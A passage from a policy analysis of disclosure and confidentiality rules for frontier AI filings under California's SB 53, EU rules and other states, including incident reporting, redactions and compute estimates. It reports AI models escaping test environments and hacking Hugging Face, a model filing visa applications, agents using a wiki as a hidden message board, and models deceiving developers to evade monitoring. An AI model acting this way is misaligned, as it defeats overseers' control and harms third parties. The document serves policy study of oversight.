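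Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of this risk from internal use. The default schedule is every three months, but a developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing. The law does not define "reasonable" or give Cal OES the power to reject the developer's choice. If the developer of Run B, the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples, starts using the model internally on 1 August and sends its summaries at the end of each quarter, Cal OES should hear about the model by the end of September. If it sends them every January and July instead, Cal OES may not hear until January.

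SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses the risk from internal use, and to comply with that framework, but it does not directly order the assessments. A developer that commits to few assessments in its framework will therefore have few to summarise.

SB 53 also gives Cal OES no power to demand the full assessment behind a summary, whereas the European Commission can formally request more documents from a developer. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues more broadly that transparency alone is not enough.

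Within Cal OES, only staff with "a specific need to know the information" may access these summaries, so an official who plans for wildfires should not be able to open them. The rule resembles the one for classified information, but it does not require a security clearance, and SB 53 has no penalty for an official who leaks a summary. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, makes it a crime to leak a compute report.

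### Incident reports

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
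- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

The report can be very short. Cal OES's form must include fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. If the developer learns more later, it may file an amended report but does not have to.

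If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority might be a police force rather than Cal OES. This leaves a small gap in the confidentiality rules, because SB 53's exemption for incident reports covers only those submitted to Cal OES. A police force could probably withhold the report as an investigative record, under a different exemption. It is also unclear whether the developer would still have to report the incident to Cal OES.

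The need-to-know rule does not apply to incident reports, perhaps because officials may have to share them quickly in an emergency. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the fine of up to $1 million for not reporting applies only to those with revenue above $500 million.

### Employee reports

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that their employer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

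Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update. Reports made this way stay inside the company unless someone passes them on, so they do not become government records.

The definition of a covered employee excludes many people who might notice a problem. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. One amendment removed contractors. An engineer outside the safety team can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but SB 53's records exemption would not cover the report. To keep it confidential, the Attorney General would have to rely on general exemptions or on the hotline's confidentiality rule, which applies during the initial review of a call.

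### What a public records request could reach

Suppose a journalist asks Cal OES for the latest internal-use summary from Run B's developer. Under the California Public Records Act, Cal OES normally has ten days to decide whether to release it. If it refuses, the journalist can go directly to court.

Without a special exemption, Cal OES would have to argue that the summary contained trade secrets, or that the public interest in withholding it clearly outweighed the public interest in releasing it. It would also have to release any parts it could reasonably separate from the rest. Under SB 53, it only has to show that the document is an internal-use summary. The entire document is then exempt, even if the developer reports only that it found no serious risk. The exemption has no expiry date and no exception for an overriding public interest.

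The exemption does not forbid release, so Cal OES might choose to publish an incident report, although other laws protecting trade secrets could still prevent this. Cal OES has much less freedom to release internal-use summaries because of the need-to-know rule.

The journalist might do better to ask for records other than the reports themselves, such as the letters in which developers set their reporting schedules or any log of how many reports Cal OES has received. Cal OES could object on general grounds, but the state constitution requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly.

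The constitution also requires the legislature to justify any new limit on access with a finding that identifies the interest the limit protects and the need to protect it. SB 53's one-sentence finding is that releasing the reports could endanger the public or hinder the response to an incident. The finding does not mention trade secrets, although other parts of the law protect them.

### Can the annual reports be anonymous?

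From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must produce a similar report about complaints from covered employees. Both reports must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The two agencies must send their reports to the Governor and the legislature. SB 53 does not separately require them to publish the reports, but the California Assembly's *Record of State and Local Agency Reports Received* (2026) directs readers to a public website for reports that agencies send to the legislature in this way.

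It will be hard to keep companies anonymous because SB 53 covers so few of them. Suppose six companies have frontier models and Cal OES reports one incident without any details. An outsider who guesses at random has a one in six chance of naming the right company. A competitor that knows it was not responsible has a one in five chance. In general, if *n* companies could have had the incident, the chances are:

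outsider: 1 ÷ *n*

competitor among the *n*: 1 ÷ (*n* − 1)

Each extra detail makes *n* smaller. If Cal OES added that the incident involved internal use of an unreleased model, and only two companies were known to be testing one at the time, an outsider's chance of guessing the company would rise to one in two. Each of the two companies would know whether the other was responsible.

Cal OES could not realistically keep some incidents anonymous. If a model helped to kill more than 50 people, the press would probably identify it long before Cal OES published its statistics. Anonymity matters most when a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone, because the public may not know about it. Other developers would most want to understand this kind of incident, but Cal OES could not explain in any detail how the model got around its controls without giving clues about whose model it was.

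Even a count of zero would be informative, because it would imply that Cal OES had reviewed no incident reports from any company, including companies whose models were publicly known to have misbehaved.

The Attorney General's report also has to protect individuals. If it described a single complaint about weak testing for biological weapons, an employer with a biosecurity team of five might work out who had complained.

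### How the internal-use assessments became confidential

In July 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, announced a version of the bill that would have made more information public. Companies would have published their risk evaluations, with redactions to protect intellectual property, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. They would also have reported critical incidents to the Attorney General, as a July analysis by a California Assembly committee confirms.

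The bill had changed considerably by September. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis for members about to vote, lists 13 recent changes. Under one of them, developers no longer had to publish assessments of internal use, even in redacted form, and instead had to send Cal OES only confidential summaries. Other changes limited some kinds of critical incident to those that caused actual harm, dropped independent audits that would have been required from 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

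A revised California Assembly committee analysis shows that, by then, incident reports also went to Cal OES. Companies may find it easier to be candid with an emergency agency than with the Attorney General, who can sue them, but SB 53 also allows for the Attorney General to hold incident reports and pass them on.

It is unclear who asked for the internal-use assessments to become confidential. The legislative analysis does not attribute the change to anyone. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. That makes industry pressure a plausible explanation, but it does not show who wanted this amendment.

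In its letter of support, Anthropic listed the confidential summaries among the bill's requirements and praised the bill as a whole. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. They considered quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from Cal OES.

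In support, the trade groups quoted a warning from the Governor's expert working group that specific vulnerabilities "should be disclosed carefully". The quotation fits their argument poorly, because the working group wanted companies that could fix a vulnerability to hear about it before it was disclosed more widely, but the trade groups were objecting to a confidential filing with one state agency. Their worry about theft is more persuasive, since one office would hold summaries from most of the leading developers.

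### The first year

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where developers can submit internal-use summaries and both developers and the public can report incidents. The page describes all these submissions as confidential. Legislative analysts had estimated that the work could cost Cal OES a few million dollars a year, plus setup costs.

There is no known public count of the filings Cal OES has received. A large developer that had a frontier model throughout 2026 and followed the default schedule should have sent at least three internal-use summaries by December, assuming it had carried out assessments. The public cannot check whether any developer sent them.

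More is known about incidents that the law did not cover. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI itself revealed the hack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, and that none of these incidents triggered California's disclosure rules.

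According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state's position was that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is understandable under the law's definitions, since no deaths or injuries were reported and the hack was far smaller than the catastrophes the law describes. It came closest to the category for deceptive models, but that requires a model to deceive its own developer and to show materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has instead blamed the compute threshold. Either the definitions or the compute threshold would have kept the hack out of Cal OES's mandatory reports.

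The same reasoning applies to the visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted to the State Department. Hoefer notes that they were incomplete and did not compromise the department's systems.

The EU did receive a report about Hugging Face from OpenAI, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The brief also points out that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that AI agents had hacked. None of that information reached the public through mandatory reports. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to models in training, evaluation or internal use.

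Cal OES may still know more about the hack than the public does. If OpenAI reassessed, after the escape, the catastrophic risk of using a frontier model internally, it had to send Cal OES a summary. Nobody outside the company and the state government could tell whether it sent one.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, investigated OpenAI after the hack and sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It is unclear whether the lawsuit relies on SB 53. The lawsuit could still make more information public than the law's confidential filings do, because court records are generally open.

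The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. It concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that deciding how to sort incident reports is one of the important early decisions. Its writers know the system well, but some now have a stake in it. Michael Chen has since joined Cal OES, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the Governor's working group, has since joined Anthropic.

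Confidential filings can contain the evidence Carnegie describes, but only the officials who read them will see it. An academic studying whether internal use is becoming more dangerous would have to rely on what companies choose to publish.

### What the Governor's recommendations would change

Governor Newsom responded to the incidents on 18 September. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts. The agency had to consider four ideas:

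- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' offices to carry out audits
- having such organisations verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more losses of control, including those that developers had recently reported.

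The order did not call for the agency to reconsider the records exemption. When the Governor of California announced the recommendations on 18 November, he proposed expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and "transparency into automated AI R&D". The announcement does not specify which of the new information would be public.

Wider incident reporting could make the annual statistics more useful and less likely to expose a company's confidential information. If six companies reported 40 near misses in a year, Cal OES could publish a table of common causes without revealing much about any one company. With only one or two incidents, it has little to aggregate.

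An independent verifier would probably need to read the full internal-use assessment, which Cal OES sees only in summary. If the verifier then sent its own report to the state, SB 53's exemption would not clearly cover that report, so a new law would need to settle whether the public could request it.

The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on that legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

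### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. When New York's governor signed her state's law in December 2025, she announced that large developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. She said a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would issue annual reports.

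It is less clear how far the two states protect what developers submit. Their general freedom-of-information laws protect trade secrets and some other commercial information, but to withhold that other information, an agency usually has to show that disclosure would harm the company's competitive position. Unless an AI law adds an exemption like California's, officials might have to release parts of an incident report that would not help a competitor.

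This could weaken California's exemption in practice. A developer that operates in all three states may have to report the same incident to each. A journalist could then request the report from whichever state protects it least, even if Cal OES refused to release its own copy.

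## What must companies publish themselves, and what may they leave out?

The authorities publish so little of what they receive that most public information about frontier models comes from the developers. California requires developers to publish safety documents, and the EU requires a summary of their training data. Neither requires them to publish how much compute a model took, or to announce a training run before the model comes out. In late 2026 some companies published more than the law required, but they also withheld a great deal.

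### California's two public documents

The first document SB 53 requires is a safety framework, which a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million must write, follow and post on its website. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

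The law does not specify how much detail each topic needs, so a developer could cover the security of its weights in one paragraph or twenty pages. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail as one of the choices California has to make early.

The second document is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their framework.

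Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Access given mainly for development or evaluation does not count. The developer of Run B, the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples, could therefore use its model internally for a year without publishing a transparency report, and could probably also submit it for federal review without publishing one. But if it gave "trusted partners" early access so they could strengthen their own systems, this would probably count as deployment, and the report would be due before the public launch.

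A developer can include the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, the long technical report that many AI companies publish with a new model. Companies also publish system cards for models below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so publishing one does not reveal whether a model exceeds it.

### The EU's summary of training content

The EU requires developers to publish a training summary for every general-purpose model on the EU market, including open-source models and models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form they must fill in. The form has three parts: general information about the developer, the model and the data; a list of data sources; and an account of how the developer handled matters such as copyright and illegal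 content.

The summary is mainly meant to help people use their legal rights. A newspaper could use it to check whether a developer had scraped its website, because the developer must normally name the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content it took. But developers must list a third party's private dataset only if the public already knows about it, and they can keep the exact mix of their sources secret. An older California law also requires developers to post documentation about their training data.

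The summary reveals very little about compute. The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D needs the number of training tokens, but the form asks only which of three very broad ranges the data falls into. For text, the highest range starts at 10 trillion tokens, so Run A's developer, with 20 trillion, and Run B's, with 30 trillion, would tick the same box. A reader who also knew that Run B's model had 1 trillion parameters could work out a minimum:

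6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

The true figure is three times higher. The reader would know that the model had passed the EU's threshold but not whether it had passed California's. Most leading companies also keep their parameter counts secret, so readers can't make even this calculation for their models.

### When the Code of Practice requires publication

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must write a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, and give both to the AI Office.

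Under Measure 10.2 of the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a signatory must publish summarised versions of its framework and model reports only if, and only as far as, this is "necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A published summary of a model report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the developer's safety and security measures. The signatory need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies under the Code as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

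The condition leaves a lot of room for argument. A developer could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office has the full report and can assess the risk without the public's help. Researchers could reply that a proper assessment requires publication because they might find mistakes the AI Office had missed. The signatory first decides whether to publish, and the AI Office would have to challenge that decision.

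For a company that also operates in California, the condition matters most for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Run B's developer has to publish a transparency report under SB 53 whatever the Code requires. Run A used too little compute for SB 53 to require one, so the Code may be the only thing that would make its developer publish a safety summary. This range probably includes some of the strongest models of 2026, given what Anthropic has disclosed about its training compute.

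Signing the Code is also optional. When it opened for signature in summer 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign must still satisfy the AI Office that it complies with the Act, but it has not promised to publish summaries.

### No duty to publish training compute

Neither EU nor Californian rules require companies to include training compute in the documents they publish. The EU's training summary covers data, and the Code's published summaries cover risks and safeguards. The Code's separate technical documentation form includes training compute, but signatories complete that section for regulators, and the Code only encourages them to consider publishing the documentation.

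These duties also don't make current training runs public, because California's transparency report and the EU's training summary are not due until the model is released. A safety framework is already public during training, but it describes the company's general procedures and does not have to mention any particular run. The EU's training notification can reveal a run in progress, but only to the Commission.

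### What developers may remove

Section 22757.12(f) of SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

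Suppose Run B's developer tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. The developer could remove the pathogen's name from what it publishes and explain that it had removed a technical detail that might help an attacker. If even that explanation revealed too much, the developer could explain less.

No agency has to approve redactions in advance, and developers do not have to send California the unredacted text. The Attorney General could still seek that text in an investigation, which is the main value of requiring developers to keep it for five years.

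The Code lets signatories remove material from their published summaries to avoid undermining safety or security measures, or to protect "sensitive commercial information". That phrase is probably broader than "trade secret". For example, a disappointing test result that might put off customers is commercially sensitive but would be harder to describe as a trade secret.

| | SB 53 | Code of Practice |
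|---|---|---|
| Grounds for removal | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, compliance with other laws | Effectiveness of safety and security measures, sensitive commercial information |
| Must the public version explain what is missing? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | No |
| Does an authority receive the full text? | Not routinely | Yes, the AI Office normally does |

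The Code therefore gives the regulator more than SB 53 does, while SB 53 gives the reader a better idea of what is missing.

Neither rule helps with information that a developer never puts in the document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gives an example. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was reviewing a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and only summarized the results, with no blacked-out passages to mark what was left out.

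### Anthropic's redactions in 2026

When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic let METR read five passages that it had redacted from the public version and answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. An outside reviewer with this access can tell readers more convincingly than the developer can whether the redacted passages change the conclusion.

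According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI was "not yet" speeding up the company's research by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

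The missing qualification mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. That rule would be hard to use here because the public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It is also unclear whether the models were large enough to count as frontier models.

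On 5 November, after about eleven weeks of work, METR published its own investigation into how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic gave it internal data on both main stages of training and on training compute, along with benchmark scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed staff.

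In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

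METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. SB 53 similarly requires companies to describe their redactions, but here the evaluator gave the explanation, under a contract.

Readers can still check one part of the argument, METR's published analysis of benchmark scores, which found that scores had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Uncertainty about the scores alone gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The evidence that might have narrowed this range is mostly secret, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also accepted that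 the redactions made the work harder to check.

METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the speed-up, so the public learned something useful about Anthropic's compute without seeing the figures. An authority that held confidential training notifications could publish similar findings.

### What OpenAI published voluntarily

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of how well the company's models predict text. The measure is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a good model gives a high probability to the one that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens:

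log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss", and a lower loss is better.

No law required OpenAI to publish the data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki conceded that the data gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He wants developers to use perplexity as a common measure of progress.

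The release covered 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. They left out of the fit an internal model that was included in the data.

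The figures do not reveal training compute, because a developer can reduce loss with better data or methods as well as with more computation. They also exclude reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. Outsiders cannot repeat the test without OpenAI's code.

The release prompted Kaplan to publish Anthropic's own loss curve twelve days later, with the remark that AI companies rarely share such data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already given a snapshot of how the company divides its compute among activities. But shares of a company's total do not give the compute for any one model.

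### How outsiders estimate training compute

When a developer keeps its training compute secret, researchers try to estimate it. Epoch AI, which tracks AI models, uses the same two formulas that a developer would, but fills in the missing numbers from company statements, news reports and leaks. If it has too little information for either formula, it may infer compute from the model's benchmark scores. This is less reliable, because better training methods can raise scores without more compute.

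GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a good example. OpenAI never published its training compute, but the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the company had used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32% to 36% of their peak speed. An A100's peak is 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, and 95 days is about 8.2 million seconds. Taking the middle of each range:

25,000 × (8.2 × 10^6) × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations

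Epoch's own estimate is about 2.1 × 10^25. The lowest reported inputs give 1.9 × 10^25 and the highest give 2.4 × 10^25.

The other formula gives almost the same answer. GPT-4 reportedly used 280 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 13 trillion tokens:

6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations

This is less reassuring than it looks because both sets of numbers came from the same report, so an error in that report could make both estimates wrong.

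The uncertainty is therefore wider than the range of the inputs. Epoch expects even its most confident estimates to be accurate only to within a factor of 3. For GPT-4, that would mean between 7 × 10^24 and 6.3 × 10^25 operations, a range that includes the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The least certain compute estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 (Ritchie 2026, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*). If Epoch correctly estimated Run B's compute at 1.8 × 10^26 but with that much uncertainty, the range would run from 6 × 10^24 to 5.4 × 10^27. The lower end is below all three regimes' thresholds, and the upper end is more than 50 times California's. An estimate this uncertain could not show that a developer had failed to notify the Commission or had wrongly treated a model as outside SB 53.

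Ritchie found that about half of the models she looked at had no estimate, and that most of these were frontier models. Almost none of the past year's leading models had even a rough estimate, and no company had reported an exact figure. According to Kaplan, the estimates that did exist for Claude models had typically been too high.

Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argues that companies should have to publish their training compute, since they already track it. Ritchie, a co-author, says the figures would help show whether progress comes mainly from more computation or from better methods. Progress from computation is limited by how fast companies can build chip factories, data centres and power supplies, while better methods could spread much faster.

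The Commission's guidelines specify which computation counts and how accurate the estimate must be. This removes much of the risk that companies might count operations differently and publish figures that are hard to compare. A developer that has notified the Commission about a model has therefore already calculated a figure it could publish.

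## Do the reasons given for secrecy hold up?

Companies and governments give four main reasons for keeping developers' filings secret: protecting trade secrets, keeping models safe from thieves and attackers, encouraging companies to be candid, and protecting investigations. Each is a good reason to withhold part of a filing, but not all of it. The reasons are weakest for basic facts, such as whether a developer filed at all, which outsiders need in order to check that the rules are working.

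### Trade secrets

Competitors could learn from a training notification what a developer is about to do. If they learned in June that Run B had started, they could bring forward their own launch or cut their prices before the resulting model came out. A description of the training methods would be useful for much longer, because it could save a rival months of experiments. Keeping methods secret may also have a safety benefit. Anthropic said it redacted evidence from METR's investigation to avoid accelerating other developers, and a government worried about the pace of AI might agree with that reason.

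One objection to secrecy is that companies disclose this kind of information when it suits them, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in late 2026. But both chose what to publish and when, and both conceded that publishing it helped their competitors.

A better objection is that disclosure does less competitive damage when every developer has to do it than when only one does. Run B's developer would reveal its compute figure but learn its rivals' figures. The exchange would be unequal, because the leading company probably has more to lose, and a developer outside the rule would learn everyone else's figures without revealing its own. The AI Act reduces the second problem by covering any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

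The argument is strong for architecture and training methods, and weak for a model's name or the existence of a run once the model is on sale. The compute figure is harder to judge, but an authority could make it less revealing by publishing a range. Using the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a rival who knew Run B's exact figure would guess 1.2 trillion parameters. If the rival knew only that the figure was between 10^26 and 10^27, the same method would give:

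√(10^26 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.9 × 10^12 parameters

√(10^27 ÷ 120) ≈ 2.9 × 10^12 parameters

Although the upper guess is more than three times the lower one, the public would still know that the model had exceeded both the EU's threshold and California's.

### Security

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. A thief would want to know where the developer stores the weights, who has access to them and how they are protected. The Commerce Department's questions would have covered much of this, along with the results of dangerous-capability tests. The date a training run started can also help a thief. Run B takes about six weeks on 100,000 chips, so a spy who knew it had started in mid-June would expect the weights to be finished by the end of July.

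Most of the basic facts would be much less useful to a thief. Foreign intelligence services already know which companies build the best models, and satellite images and planning records can reveal the largest data centres. Knowing how much compute a training run used does not help anyone break into a server. Secrecy can also hide a company's poor security from customers and researchers who might press it to improve.

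Defenders of secrecy can reply that facts which are harmless separately become dangerous together. A model's name, its completion date and the data centre that holds its weights would together help an attacker choose a target. This is a good reason to keep the data centre secret, but the name and date are of little use to an attacker without it.

Some security information needs protection only for a while. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. In its first post about the hack, OpenAI (2026) said the flaw was in another company's software and that it was working with the vendor on a fix, but it did not name the product. A week later it identified the product as Artifactory, which stores software packages. Security researchers often delay publication like this so that a vendor can fix a flaw before attackers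 hear of it.

### Candour

A law can require a company to report its training compute, but it is much harder to make the company volunteer doubts about a safety test. A company that expects to be quoted in a newspaper or a lawsuit will probably write as little as the law allows. The European Commission has tried to reduce this fear. Its template for reporting serious incidents makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

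The best evidence for the candour argument comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

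NASA removes names and other identifying details from each report. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA normally imposes no penalty. The system has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year recently. Few of those pilots would have had much reason to write to the FAA under their own names.

There are several reasons to doubt that this would work as well for frontier AI:

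- Pilots report voluntarily, while AI developers have a legal duty to file and can face fines for leaving things out.
- NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but hiding one of six companies is much harder.
- NASA does not punish pilots, whereas the AI Office can fine the companies that report to it.

NASA also publishes many of the reports in a public, searchable database, with identifying details removed. It keeps the pilot's name secret so it can tell other pilots what went wrong. The rules for AI filings mostly keep the account of what went wrong secret too.

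Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because a few large companies there also have a legal duty to report. American plant operators must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of certain events within hours, and the regulator routinely posts the notices on its website without sensitive security details. Operators have kept filing for decades. No one can know how much franker they would have been in private, but publication has not stopped the system from working.

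The nuclear power industry also has a confidential reporting system. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the companies fund, studies events at their plants and has shared reports with the regulator on condition that they stay confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court in Washington let the regulator withhold these reports from a campaign group. The court reasoned that companies might stop volunteering information if the government released it. It thought companies were much less likely to withhold information that the government could compel, although publicity might still make that information less reliable. On this reasoning, the argument that secrecy encourages candour is much weaker for a compulsory training notification than for an engineer's voluntary account of a near miss.

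Confidentiality does not guarantee that companies will share information, even when combined with legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies confidentiality and protection from lawsuits when they share threat information. Yet the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the main programme fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The number fell partly because a major contributor stopped sharing over security concerns.

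There is little evidence about AI companies specifically. When *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) appeared, no one had comprehensively analysed which reporting designs suited which circumstances. The EU's experience so far is not encouraging. Article 78 protected the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered, but the AI Office still found them insufficient, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

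Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose most attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Confidentiality does not solve this problem, but compulsory reporting could, because filing a report would no longer single out the honest companies.

The candour argument therefore supports keeping near misses, doubts about test results and explanations of what went wrong confidential. It gives little reason to withhold a name, a date or a compute figure, because a developer does not need to be especially candid to report those.

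### Investigations and incident response

An authority planning a surprise inspection has to keep it secret. A company under cyberattack also has good reason not to tell the attacker what it knows. If thieves had copied Run B's weights, an early announcement might prompt them to hide the copy before the police could find it.

But a company under investigation already knows a lot about the investigation. OpenAI knows when it filed its report about the wiki that its agents used as a message board, so the Commission would not have warned it of anything by publishing the date. Withholding the name of a company that has received a formal request for information may protect its reputation or prevent other companies from preparing their answers, but the company already knows about the request.

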